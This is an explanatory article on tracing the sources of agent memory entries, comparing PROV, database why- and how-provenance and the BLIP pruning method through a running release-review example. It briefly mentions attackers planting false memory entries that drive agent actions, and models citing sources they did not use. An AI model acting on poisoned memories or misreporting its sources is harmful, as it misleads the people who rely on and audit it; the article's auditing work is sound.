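# Lineage of memory entries that language models write from many sources

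## Memory entries that a language model writes from many sources

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools, reading documents and exchanging messages with people or other agents. The model retains nothing between calls and works from its context, the text that the program passes to it in each call. Developers therefore give agents a long-term memory, a store of short texts (memory entries) that the program can put back into the context days or months later. Often a language model writes these entries from chat messages, document passages, tool results and older entries, and its wording may not match any of them. Tracing how the agent came to hold a belief or follow a rule therefore requires a separate record of what went into the entry. Provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from and how it came about. Lineage is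 the part of provenance that names the sources and older entries behind a given entry.

### How an agent's memory grows

*MemFactory* (2026), a software framework for building and training agent memory, has the usual parts. An extractor pulls facts out of raw conversation. An updater compares each new fact with existing entries, then adds the fact, changes or deletes an existing entry, or does nothing. A retriever finds the entries relevant to the current question and gives them to the model.

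A language model can combine information from several sources when it updates its memory. The agent in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) fetches the stored entries closest in meaning to a new candidate, along with recently processed ones, before deciding whether to add the candidate, merge it or skip it. Merging means writing new text. The prompt for that step in *PSD* (2026), a paper on memory for language model agents, calls for a "clean, merged factual value combining the old and new information seamlessly". When the model does this well, it is harder for a reader to tell where the old information ends and the new begins.

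In a rewrite, a model replaces or merges memory entries by writing new text, and the output of one rewrite is an input to the next. In *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (2026), every message triggers a rewrite. A small model reads the ten most recent messages, the whole existing profile of the research project and the newest exchange, then updates the profile, keeping the latest value where two conflict. In *Thinking Ahead* (2026), once 50 new facts have accumulated, a model merges groups of facts that are similar and close in time into single facts, and the system keeps the identifiers of the originals. An entry's fan-in is the number of original sources behind it, directly or through other entries. After a few rewrites, the fan-in can far exceed the number of items the model read in the last one. For example, an entry that merges five older ones,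 each written from five different messages, has a fan-in of 25, and the model that wrote it may have read none of those messages.

Commercial products now run the same loop. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a job that reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. Developers can attach the new store to later sessions. The job's record lists the input store and the sessions once for the whole job. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process in ChatGPT that draws on many conversations and revises what it has stored as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. The process can make this change from the old entry and the current date, even if the user never mentions coming home.

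### A running example

Suppose an agent helps a software team with its releases. One afternoon it writes to its memory with four sources in its context:

- a, a ticket listing the payments module among the contents of the 12 June release;
- b, a company policy under which nothing with the payments module ships without a security review;
- c, a chat message in which a colleague writes that the 12 June release needs a security review;
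- d, a message about lunch.

The model writes the entry "The 12 June release needs a security review". This follows from a and b together but from neither alone, and it also follows from c alone. Nobody can tell from the entry whether the model used a and b, only c, or all three.

The difference matters if, for example, the team moves the payments module to July. If the entry rests on the ticket and the policy, it is now out of date. If it rests on the chat message, whether it is out of date depends on the colleague's reason for mentioning the review. The colleague may have known of a separate reason for it, such as a new login page, or may have drawn the same conclusion from the same ticket and policy. In the second case, the chat message was never independent confirmation.

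### Why one source pointer fails

A single field that holds a source's identifier is enough to trace a value in an ordinary data warehouse, but not a memory entry that a language model writes from many sources. Zep (2026), a company that sells memory software for agents, explains why in *How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory*. A warehouse program copies or transforms one value in a fixed way, so one pointer captures the whole history. A language model reads several sources in one prompt and may draw on any subset of them. In the running example, a pointer to c leaves out the ticket and the policy. A pointer to a, the ticket, is worse, since nobody who reads the ticket alone would conclude that the release needs a review. Searching for matching words afterwards does not help either, because the search would pick out c, whose wording is closest, whether or not the model relied on it.

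Zep gives two further reasons. First, when a system merges "J. Smith" and "John Smith" into one person, facts from two sets of sources end up under one name, and a pointer created before the merger covers only one of those sets. Second, when a new message overrides an old fact, a pointer to the fact's origin can't also record the message that overrode it. Zep's product instead keeps a set of links on every fact.

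Some systems link a memory entry to its writer. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can tell from an audit log which agent and session a memory came from. The log is a good place to start looking for an entry's sources, but a session can run to hundreds of messages, and the entry may also draw on older entries from elsewhere.

Auditors have more reason to care where a memory entry came from when agents share a store, as Anthropic's product allows. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that the patterns dreaming brings out include workflows that agents converge on and preferences shared across a team. A habit that several agents fell into can thus return to all of them as a memory entry that reads much like a rule set by a person. If every agent on a project books a security review before each release, an auditor will want to know whether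 the practice came from a policy, one remark in a chat, or only the agents' own earlier behaviour.

The origin of a belief can also change how much weight it deserves. In Zep's example, an agent queries its memory about a patient and gets back one sentence saying that the patient has a penicillin allergy. A model wrote the sentence from an electronic health record, a laboratory report and something the patient typed into an intake chat. A doctor would treat a clinician's record and a patient's passing remark differently, but the sentence reads the same whichever it came from.

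OpenAI warns users on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory made from it. Someone who wants to remove the information therefore has to find every place it was saved.

### Exposure, influence and support

An entry can be "made from" a source in several senses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording and checking what agents do, distinguishes these senses by how one would test whether each holds.

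Exposure relates an entry to everything in the model's context when the model wrote the entry. In the example, that includes all four sources. The survey calls this relation Use, which means only that the software around the model supplied the text to that step. The software can log this automatically.

Influence is how much the text would have differed without a given source. The nearest relation in the survey is Depend-on, which holds if the step would have behaved differently had the source been absent or different. An investigator establishes this dependence by removing or altering the source and running the step again, or by tracking how information flows through the system. Even a detailed log doesn't contain it, because a log covers only the run that took place. In the running example, the model can still reach the entry from a and b if c is removed, and from c if either a or b is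 removed. Someone who removes one source at a time may well conclude that none of them mattered.

A source supports a claim if it gives good reason to believe the claim. According to Wang and colleagues, a third party can determine this by reading only the two texts, provided the annotators have agreed beforehand how good the reason must be. Support doesn't depend on whether the agent read the source.

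Each of these can occur without the other two. The lunch message is a case of exposure alone. It was in the context, but the model would have written the same sentence without it, and it is not evidence about releases. The update prompt in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) includes a warning that a memory the model retrieved during a task may have been irrelevant to solving it.

A source can support an entry without having contributed to it. For example, the head of security might have put the 12 June release on a review calendar that the agent has never opened. The calendar would be excellent evidence for the entry.

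Influence alone is harder to find, because a source normally has to be in the context to affect the text, but a source can also affect it indirectly. Suppose that in March a manager told the agent to write its memories as flat statements without hedges. The agent turned this into a standing instruction, and only the instruction was in the context in June. Without the manager's message, the entry might have read "probably needs a security review". The message was not in the context, and it gives no reason to think that this release needs a review.

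Security researchers worry about the combination of exposure and influence without support. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false memory that causes an action without justifying it. Attackers who plant such entries in an agent's store want this effect. According to the survey, a defence that blocks planted entries may barely change how many questions the agent answers correctly, so answer accuracy is a poor measure of whether the defence works.

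The distinctions also limit what an auditor can claim. With logs alone, an auditor can reconstruct what the agent read and did, but cannot say that the outcome would have been different without a particular message. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step, then putting the remaining resources into the ability to replay steps and a procedure for judging support, rather than into more detailed logs. They rank the agent's own account of its sources lowest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. OpenAI similarly cautions that the list of sources that can appear under a ChatGPT reply may not include every factor that shaped the response.

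### Derivation in PROV, and candidate links

In 2013 the web standards body W3C published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. PROV describes entities (such as documents), activities that use and generate them, and the agents responsible. The memory entry is an entity, and the model's act of writing it is an activity that used a, b, c and d. An archivist may add that the entry "was derived from" some of the four.

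PROV does not specify when the archivist may do so. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting would not normally count as derived from it. A derivation requires some influence, and W3C does not specify how to establish it. The lunch message is like the paint that never reached the canvas, and PROV has no test to distinguish it from the ticket. A derivation link also does not have to name the activity behind it, so linking the entry to the ticket without naming an activity is valid PROV, even though the ticket alone does not yield the entry.

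It is also unsettled whether derivation is transitive, so that if today's entry derives from last month's, and last month's from the ticket, today's entry also derives from the ticket. Paul Groth (2013), answering a user on behalf of the PROV working group, reported that the group could not agree and had therefore not defined the relation as transitive. Wang and colleagues adopt the relation under the name Derive and treat it as transitive. This seems too broad for a memory that a model keeps rewriting, since a later version can drop everything that came from the ticket.

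In the survey, Wang and colleagues add candidate links where judgements are missing. They start from a graph of a single agent run, which includes what each step read and produced. From this they compute a smaller graph for questions of evidence, which keeps links about content, such as Support and Derive, and drops those that record reading, producing and causing. On its own, the smaller graph would omit texts that the agent read on the way to an answer but that nobody has yet assessed. So the procedure looks for a path from a source to a claim or final answer through the steps that read and produced the texts in between. If it finds one, and no link already marks the source as supporting or invalidating the claim, it adds a link labelled Support-candidate. This label means that content could have flowed from one to the other, without asserting that the source supports the claim.

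Suppose that, later in the same run, the agent reads its new entry and tells a developer that the 12 June release needs a security review. Each of the four sources has a path to that answer through the entry, so all four, including the lunch message, get candidate links. A reviewer who compares c with the answer can record support, which makes the candidate link from c unnecessary. The reviewer can't record that d is irrelevant, because the survey defines no link for "assessed and found irrelevant", so the candidate link from d stays.

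The ticket and the policy fit Support links least well, because each link joins one source to one claim and neither source justifies the answer alone. If the reviewer still gives each of them a link, the graph looks the same as it would for two independent confirmations. Database researchers have an exact notation, under the names why-provenance and how-provenance, that distinguishes sources that work only together from sources that are alternatives.

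## A database query: exact why-provenance and how-provenance

A database query consists of operations with fixed definitions, so one can work out exactly which stored rows produced each row of the answer, and in what combination. Database researchers have had notations for this since the early 2000s.

### The running example as a query

Suppose the four sources are rows in a database. The ticket, a, is a row in a table of release contents and pairs the 12 June release with the payments module. The policy, b, is a row in a table of modules that need a security review. The two messages are rows in a table of chats with a topic and a date. Message c has the topic "security review" and the date 12 June. Message d has the topic "lunch" and the same date, because the lunch is also on 12 June.

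A query for the releases that need a security review has two branches. The first matches each row of release contents with a policy row for the same module (a join) and keeps only the release date (a projection). The second keeps the messages whose topic is "security review" (a selection) and takes their dates. The query then combines the two lists and removes duplicates (a union). Both branches produce 12 June, so the answer is a single row, which represents the memory entry.

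The simplest record for that row is its lineage, the set of all input rows that contributed to it. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, trace the exact definition to Cui, Widom and Wiener (2000). For a single operation, the lineage of an answer row is the largest subset of the input rows that produces exactly that row and in which every row helps produce it. For a query with several operations, the lineage is found by tracing back through each operation in turn and taking the union of the results. The lineage of the example is {a, b, c}, which leaves out the lunch message because the selection discards it. This exclusion follows from the query, whereas an archivist who used PROV had to decide the case by judgement.

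Why-provenance, which Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) introduced in *Why and Where*, shows something lineage does not: a produces the result only together with b, while c is enough alone. It is based on witnesses, which are sets of stored rows that are enough for the query to return the row in question. The four sources form 16 sets, of which ten are witnesses: the eight that contain c, plus {a, b} and {a, b, d}. Most of these contain unnecessary rows, so why-provenance lists only the sets that the query uses, one for each way of deriving the row. In the example this is {{a, b}, {c}}. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan proved that every witness contains at least one of the listed sets, so these two sets represent all ten.

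Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, went further and replaced the sets with a formula, which they called how-provenance. Each source row gets a variable. A join multiplies the variables of the rows it matches, because it needs both. Unions and projections add, because either row would do. A selection multiplies a row by 1 if it keeps the row and by 0 if it discards it. The first branch of the query gives ab, the second gives c·1 + d·0, and the whole is

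ab + c.

This provenance polynomial has one term for each way of deriving the row: from a and b together, or from c alone. (Readers who go to the 2007 paper should know that it uses "why-provenance" for the flat set that this section calls lineage.)

### Why sums and products

The choice of addition and multiplication follows from the rules that database software uses to rearrange queries so they run faster. One such rule is that joining a table with the union of two others gives the same result as joining it with each and then taking the union, which the formulas express as x(y + z) = xy + xz. Green and colleagues listed the standard rules for queries built from these operations, and proved that they hold for rows with provenance attached exactly when the provenance forms a commutative semiring. This is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual school rules,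 with a 0 and a 1 but without subtraction or division. The list deliberately omits the rule x + x = x because some databases count duplicates, so a semiring need not satisfy it.

One can later use the formula to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the query ran, by replacing its variables with values from any other semiring. If every variable is 1, ab + c becomes 2, the number of derivations. If the values are security levels, a product takes the stricter level and a sum takes the more lenient one. Suppose the ticket is confidential, the policy public and the chat message secret. Then ab and the whole formula are both confidential, so an employee with confidential clearance may read the entry but not the chat. An administrator who had only the flat set {a, b, c} would have to treat the entry as secret, in case it depended on the chat. The framework is still standard material, and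 Suciu (2026) teaches it in a course on query processing.

### What each record leaves out

Dropping the exponents and coefficients (the numbers in front of the terms) from a polynomial gives why-provenance. Merging the sets in why-provenance into one gives lineage. Neither step is reversible, as four formulas over the same three sources show.

| Polynomial | Why-provenance | Lineage | The entry after the removal of c |
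|---|---|---|---|
| ab + c | {{a, b}, {c}} | {a, b, c} | stays, from a and b |
| 2ab + c | {{a, b}, {c}} | {a, b, c} | stays, from a and b in two ways |
| a + b + c | {{a}, {b}, {c}} | {a, b, c} | stays, from a or b alone |
| abc | {{a, b, c}} | {a, b, c} | disappears |

The first two rows have the same why-provenance. The formula 2ab + c would arise if the query contained its first branch twice, for example because two teams had each added the same check. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives a more natural example, a query for trips through South America with four border crossings. One of the trips crosses from Argentina into Brazil twice. Its polynomial contains a square for the repeated crossing, but its why-provenance lists the crossing only once. Deutch and Gilad wanted to reconstruct queries from examples of their provenance, and losing the repetition made this harder,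 since infinitely many queries can lead to the same why-provenance.

For someone auditing a memory entry, reducing why-provenance to lineage does more damage than reducing how-provenance to why-provenance. It rarely matters that a derivation used the ticket twice, but it matters a good deal whether the entry still has support if the chat message turns out to be wrong. The last row of the table differs from the others on this point, even though its lineage is the same. Lineage is still enough for some purposes. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2018), who describe *PUG*, a system that explains query answers, prefer it when, for example, a user wants to know which web pages an answer about train connections came from, because lineage is easier to read and takes less computation.

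Why-provenance and polynomials also depend on how the query is written. If the second branch matched each message with itself before taking the date, the answer would be the same, but the formula would be ab + c². If it matched each "security review" message with any row of the chat table for the same date, the answer would still be the same, but the formula would include the lunch message, giving ab + c² + cd. The why-provenance would then be {{a, b}, {c}, {c, d}}. Keeping only the sets that contain no smaller listed set leaves {{a, b}, {c}}. Buneman, Khanna and Tan showed that the sets left after this step are the same for all equivalent versions of a query.

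### Copying and paraphrase

*Why and Where* also defined where-provenance, the places in the source data from which a query copied a value. These places are single cells of a table, whereas the other records refer to whole rows. In the example, the query copied "12 June" from the date cells of a and c. Where-provenance omits the policy, even though the policy is needed to connect the ticket to reviews, because the query used it only to check a match and copied nothing from it.

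So where-provenance doesn't fully explain why a result exists, even when a query produced it. Text written by a language model may have no where-provenance, because a value must equal the cell it came from, and a model that writes "security has to sign off on the mid-June release" has copied no value.

### Removing a source

Setting a source's variable to zero shows how removing that source affects an answer. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) explain that this is safe because it gives the same result as deleting the row from the database and running the query again.

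If the team moves the payments module to July, the ticket no longer holds. Setting a = 0 reduces the formula ab + c to c, so the entry now depends only on the chat message. If the colleague withdraws the message but the ticket still holds, the formula becomes ab. If both a and c are 0, the formula is 0·b + 0 = 0, and the entry disappears. An investigator can use the formula to work out the effect of removing any combination of sources without rerunning the query.

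The reverse problem, finding which sources to delete so that an entry disappears from an agent's memory, is harder. Every term of the formula must lose at least one variable, which in the example means removing c and either a or b. Deleting the company policy would also delete every other entry that depends on it. The options are easy to see with three sources, but not in general. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan report that, for queries that combine joins with unions or projections, it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of removals, and also NP-hard to decide whether an answer can be removed without losing any other, so no known method is fast in all such cases.

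### Entries made from entries

An agent's memory grows by rewrites, so a record is of little use unless it carries over from one entry to the next. Polynomials do this by substitution. Let e be an email in which the security team asks for a week's notice before any review. A second entry, "Book the security team by 5 June", needs the first entry together with e. Its formula is

(ab + c)e = abe + ce.

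This is exact, in that tracing the second entry back to the original sources would give the same formula. Setting e to zero correctly removes the second entry and leaves the first, while setting a and c to zero correctly removes both entries.

Substitution can also show that a confirmation wasn't independent. If a query had derived c from the same ticket and policy, then c = ab, and the formula for the first entry becomes ab + ab = 2ab. There are still two derivations, but both fail if the ticket does. This only works if somebody recorded how c was derived. A colleague's reasoning normally leaves no such record, in which case c has to remain a separate variable.

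Exact provenance can take up a lot of space. Suppose ten successive steps each need one of two new sources, so that each step multiplies the formula by a sum such as (x + y). The formula has only 20 letters, one per source, when it is written as a product of ten brackets, but multiplying it out gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms of ten letters each. Why-provenance has no brackets, so it has to list all 1,024 sets. Lineage lists only the 20 sources, which is one reason systems settle for it.

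The obvious remedy is to leave the formula factored and store each repeated part only once. Lee and colleagues do this with graphs in which several derivations can point to the same node, and they rewrite queries to make the graphs smaller. *SPARQLcirc* (2026) builds provenance as a circuit of gates for the same purpose. For an agent's memory, the equivalent would be a lineage graph whose nodes also record whether their inputs were all necessary or were alternatives. Such a graph grows with the number of memory rewrites, and its formula doesn't have to be multiplied out until there is a question to answer.

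Some database systems avoid storing provenance and instead compute it from the query, the answer and the source data when a user asks for it. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan call this the lazy approach. It fails once the source data is gone, so an agent cannot use it to trace a memory entry to a chat that the user has deleted. Even if the chat still exists, the lazy approach needs instructions that can be worked through backwards from the answer to the source data, and a prompt does not provide them.

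### Averages, latest values and exceptions

In every query so far, adding a source could add answers but never remove any. Many ordinary operations lack this property.

A query for the largest value runs on a table with two rows, 10 with the variable x and 20 with the variable y. The answer should be 10 if only the first row exists, but not if both do. A formula attached to the answer "10" would therefore have to be true when only x is present and false when y is also present. No formula made of sums and products can do this, because adding a source never makes a true formula false. With this argument, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen proved that polynomials attached to whole rows cannot handle maximum or minimum, and they proved a similar result for sums. Agent memory has the same problem whenever a system keeps the latest value and drops the older one, because "latest" is a maximum over dates.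 If someone deletes the newer message, the older value should come back.

Sums bring a further problem. Three test runs of 20, 10 and 15 minutes have seven possible totals, depending on which of them one counts. For 30 runs there can be more than a billion. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen avoid the list by attaching provenance to the numbers inside the answer as well as to the row. If p, q and r are the three runs, the total is

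p⊗20 + q⊗10 + r⊗15,

where the sign ⊗ ties a source to the amount it contributes. The expression has to stay unevaluated until the variables have values. In an example from *Efficient Uncertainty Tracking for Complex Queries with Attribute-level Bounds* (2021), a single row with the value 30 gives a sum of 30 if it counts once and 60 if it counts twice. An average is a sum divided by a count, so one keeps both expressions. For the three runs it is 45/3 = 15 minutes. With p = 0 it is 25/2 = 12.5 minutes.

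If an agent has stored "the tests take 15 minutes on average" and one of the three runs behind it is removed, the entry is thus false, even though the other two runs are still good. Checking only whether the entry survives would miss this, because the removal changes the number in it. The problem gets worse when later steps depend on that number. If the agent books a longer slot only when the average exceeds 14 minutes, it cannot tell whether the condition holds until the variables have values. The 2011 construction handles such conditions by keeping the whole comparison as if it were another source and evaluating it later.

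Exceptions cause a different problem because they make an entry depend on a row being absent. Suppose a table f lists releases that management has exempted from reviews, and the first branch of the query excludes those releases. Under the definition by Cui and colleagues, the entry's lineage then includes every row of f, which is safe but not very informative. Adding subtraction to the semiring seems like the natural solution, and several groups tried it.

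*On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) showed that no version of subtraction keeps all the expected rules for every semiring. The rule that fails is x(y − z) = xy − xz. It holds for ordinary tables, with or without duplicates, but not for security levels, where the natural definition makes y − z equal to y if y is less strict than z, and "never available" otherwise. If y is secret and both x and z are top secret, then x(y − z) is top secret but xy − xz is never available. Two ways of writing the same query would therefore give different people access to the answer. For security levels, the paper solves this by labelling each row with the full set of clearances that may read it, which makes the labels longer.

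Lee and colleagues instead include missing rows in their provenance graphs. In their train example, Seattle is reachable from New York with one change but not directly, and the explanation includes the missing direct connection. They can also explain why an answer is absent. For the trip from Seattle to New York, the graph lists four failed derivations, one for each city in the database as a possible place to change trains. The list is finite because only values in the database or the query are treated as possible, and any fact not in the database is treated as false. An agent's memory has no such boundary, so the fact that the agent has not seen an exemption is weak evidence that none exists.

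### Why a model's merge has no such algebra

In a query, the product ab follows from the definition of a join, which returns nothing unless both rows are present. A prompt that asks a model to merge some notes defines no comparable operation, since the prompt is the same whether the model combines the ticket with the policy or repeats the chat message. For an entry that a model wrote, ab + c therefore shows at best which combinations of sources justify the claim, whereas for the query it also records the two derivations that the query carried out.

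One could still give the model call a formula by treating it as a single operation. If the formula is the product abcd, deleting the lunch message deletes the entry. If it is the sum a + b + c + d, the entry remains even if only the lunch message is left. Trio, a database system for uncertain data that Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan describe, uses the product when it aggregates a group of rows. That is defensible for a total, because every row contributes to it. But if memory entries each have hundreds of sources, using the product would mean that deleting almost any message invalidates almost every entry.

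The rules that make substitution exact may also not hold for a language model. The union of several tables is the same in any order, but a model that merges five notes in one call may write something different if it merges three first and adds two later, or even if it repeats the same call. A sufficient set may also stop being sufficient when other sources are added. The model might produce the entry from the ticket and the policy alone, but leave it out when the lunch message is also present and the text has to be short. In that case, the two sets in {{a, b}, {c}} no longer represent all the other sufficient sets.

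A database query either returns 12 June or does not, so its results are easy to compare. For entries written by a language model, someone has to decide whether "Security must look at the payments release" counts as the same entry as "The 12 June release needs a security review" before any test can begin.

More detailed records would help only if the steps had definitions. In *Provenance Traces*, Cheney, Acar and Ahmed (2008) describe about the most detailed record imaginable for a query, containing every comparison, choice of branch and addition. Such a trace can be used to work out how the result would change if an input had a different value, as well as if it were deleted. They doubted that keeping one would be practical for a large database and meant it as a standard for judging simpler records. A similar log of an agent would record that a model read four texts and wrote a fifth, but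 it would contain no operation in between that anyone could label with a plus or a times.

The remaining option is to experiment on the model. BLIP estimates the why-provenance of an output by searching for the smallest part of the input that reproduces it. ContextCite and Shapley values measure how much each source influenced the text, without identifying sets of sources.

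## BLIP: finding the smallest part of the input that reproduces the output

Journalists in California are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases, totaling over 1.5 million pages. A language model can read a 35-page case file and return the name of the officer involved, but someone then has to find the passage that supports the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a program that finds such passages. BLIP deletes parts of the input, asks the same model the same question again and checks whether the answer stays the same. It needs no access to the model's internals.

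### Verifiable, minimal and strictly minimal provenance

A verifiable provenance is any selection of the input's sentences, in their original order, from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. It is strictly minimal if no smaller selection from it gives an equivalent answer.

In the running example, suppose each source is one sentence and the question is what the 12 June release needs before it ships. If the model reasons correctly, the minimal sets are {a, b} and {c}, as in the why-provenance of the database query. The query's sets followed from the definitions of its operations, whereas these are experimental results for one model and one wording of the question.

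BLIP can compare answers such as "yes" or a postcode exactly, and otherwise uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues tested five models as judges on 2,000 pairs of texts with known labels, and the judges were correct about 94% of the time. If a judge wrongly classifies two answers as different, BLIP keeps a sentence it could have dropped. The opposite mistake makes it drop a sentence that the answer needs.

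### The prune phase and the refine phase

An input of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible subsets, far too many to test. Deleting one sentence at a time took over two hours per question on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP therefore makes large cuts first.

In the prune phase, BLIP divides the text into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and the answer, using either a numerical measure of similarity in meaning or scores from a language model. It tests the top block alone, then the top two, and so on until the blocks reproduce the answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search for the shortest stretch of the ranking that works. Before each test, it puts the chosen blocks back in their original order, since shuffling could change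 their meaning.

In the refine phase, BLIP works through the remaining sentences from last to first. It tries deleting one sentence, then the next two, then the next four, doubling the number until a deletion changes the answer, and then goes back to one. It repeats the pass until a pass deletes nothing, which guarantees a minimal result. Working backwards saves money because successive prompts then begin with the same text, and model providers charge less for text they have just processed.

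If each source is its own block, a ranking by similarity would probably put c first in the running example. Pruning would stop there, and BLIP would return {c}. If all four sources reached the refine phase instead, BLIP would delete d, then delete c because a and b still give the answer. It would then find that it can delete neither b nor a, and return {a, b}. An administrator who sees only {c} and later learns that the colleague has withdrawn the message might delete an entry that the ticket and the policy still justify.

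A second version of BLIP, k-provenance, looks for several minimal sets. It splits the input into halves, tests each half, and keeps splitting the parts that give the answer. When a part gives the answer but neither of its halves does, BLIP prunes and refines that part. For the sources in the order a, b, c, d, the halves are {a, b} and {c, d}, so it finds both {a, b} and {c}. If the chat message (c) had arrived between the ticket (a) and the policy (b), the halves would be {a, c} and {b, d}, and the search would find only {c}. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that k-provenance can miss minimal sets. This is a serious weakness for an agent that receives messages in no particular order, because related sources may be far apart in the input.

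*RUBEN* (2026) describes a tool that explains answers drawn from retrieved documents. The tool applies a stricter condition, counting a set only if that set and every larger set containing it reproduce the answer. It starts with the full input, moves to smaller sets, and skips every subset of a set that has failed. In the running example, it would find both minimal sets with 12 of the 16 possible tests, whatever the order of the messages. According to *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), which sets out the algorithm, the worst case still takes 2ⁿ tests for n sources. That rules out a complete search over hundreds of messages unless most sets fail early.

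### When more text spoils the answer

Adding a sentence to the input can make a model lose an answer it gave without that sentence. Lin and colleagues call a task strongly monotonic if this never happens, which means that adding sentences to a verifiable provenance always produces another verifiable provenance. They call a task weakly monotonic if, starting from any verifiable provenance, the remaining sentences can be added one by one in at least one order without losing the answer.

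BLIP can stop too early when a task is not monotonic. In one example from the paper, the model produces the answer only when given sentence 1 alone, sentences 1 to 3, or all four sentences. BLIP deletes sentence 4 and then stops, because deleting any one of the remaining sentences loses the answer. The result {1, 2, 3} is minimal but not strictly minimal, since sentence 1 alone is enough.

Strong monotonicity rules this out. Weak monotonicity, as Lin and colleagues define it, does not, although they state a theorem that it does. Suppose that {1, 4} and {1, 2, 4} also reproduce the answer. Every verifiable provenance then has a path up to the full input, so the task is weakly monotonic, yet BLIP can still delete sentence 4 first and get stuck at {1, 2, 3}. The proof relies on a path from {1} to {1, 2, 3}, but the definition only guarantees one from {1} to the full input.

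To measure strong monotonicity, the researchers took one minimal set for each question, enlarged it at random in 100 ways and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The averages for three models were between 88% and 94%. These are shares of enlarged sets, so the share of tasks in which no enlargement changed the answer can only be the same or lower. They found the kind of path that weak monotonicity requires in 97% to 99% of tasks, but they again started from only one minimal set, while the definition requires a path from every verifiable provenance. Both results are therefore better read as upper estimates.

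### Accuracy, size and cost

Lin and colleagues used 500 pairs of questions and documents from each of five collections. They first gave each model the question, its answer and the numbered text, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. The sentences the models named were enough to reproduce the answer in about 65% of cases for gpt-4o-mini, 74% for gpt-4o and 53% for gemini-2-flash. All three models are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, so these rates and the monotonicity figures may be out of date.

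BLIP scores 100% on this measure by design, because it tests a selection before returning it. The size of the selection and the cost of finding it are more informative. Costs in the table are relative to answering the question once from the full text.

| Collection | Answer reproduced from sentences gpt-4o-mini named | Answer reproduced from the most similar 10% of the text | Size of BLIP's selection | Cost of BLIP |
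|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 62% | 78% | 3.3% of the text | 1.3 |
| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 68% | 69% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 65% | 55% | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 59% | 62% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 71% | 49% | 11.3% | 1.2 |

Finding a selection took 4 to 10 seconds on average, not counting the similarity measurements, which the researchers made in advance. Asking for up to five minimal sets instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8.

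None of these collections has an agreed list of the right source sentences, but the rows behind each answer are known for two further sets of 100 questions about tables. BLIP's selections always contained those rows, and contained nothing else in 96% to 100% of cases. When the models named the rows themselves, they got exactly the right ones in 58% to 83% of cases.

### What a sufficient set leaves open

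BLIP finds sources that could have produced an answer. If it returns {c}, the model may still have relied on a and b when it was given all four sources. Even finding both {a, b} and {c} does not show which sources the model relied on, so the result does not measure influence.

Finding text that reproduces an answer does not establish that the text supports it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a scientific paper came out. The model gives the right answer from a single line in that paper's reference list, which cites a different paper that happens to have the same year. Only a person can reject such a selection, so the k-provenance search lets the user inspect each result and stop at the first good one.

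Lin and colleagues call BLIP's results for averages unstable. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 is enough on its own to reproduce it. The memory entry "the tests take 15 minutes on average" from the previous section has the same problem. It came from runs of 20, 10 and 15 minutes, and BLIP could return only the 15-minute run, or only the other two, though the entry depends on all three. Negation causes similar trouble. If the agent checked a list of exempted releases and found nothing about 12 June, the model would probably give the same answer without the list, so BLIP would drop the list. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend BLIP for questions that correspond to selections, joins and unions, and for counts and totals of positive numbers.

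A model error can also make a selection spurious. For example, the model may fail to answer from a passage that a person would find sufficient, so BLIP searches other parts of the input or keeps more text.

In a study with eight participants and four documents, people rated BLIP's selections 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. They said the selection contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. Some selections contained too little for readers, and others too much. One selection from a police report listed a reporting officer under the details of the use of force, which was enough for the model but left readers unsure whether that officer had used force. Another included a sentence naming Amazon, which the model needed but readers did not, because they had already recognised the company from its number of employees.

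### From one answer to an entry with many claims

BLIP looks for the sources of an answer to one question, but a memory entry may contain a dozen separate claims. Suppose the agent also reads e, the security team's email asking for a week's notice, and writes: "The 12 June release includes the payments module and needs a security review. The security team wants a week's notice." The minimal sets that reproduce the whole entry are {a, b, e} and {a, c, e}. These sets do not show that c alone is enough to reproduce the claim about the review, or that e has nothing to do with that claim.

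Splitting the entry into claims restores this. The claim about the payments module depends on {a}, the claim about the review on either {a, b} or {c}, and the claim about the notice on {e}. Splitting also keeps the record short, much as factoring shortens a provenance formula.

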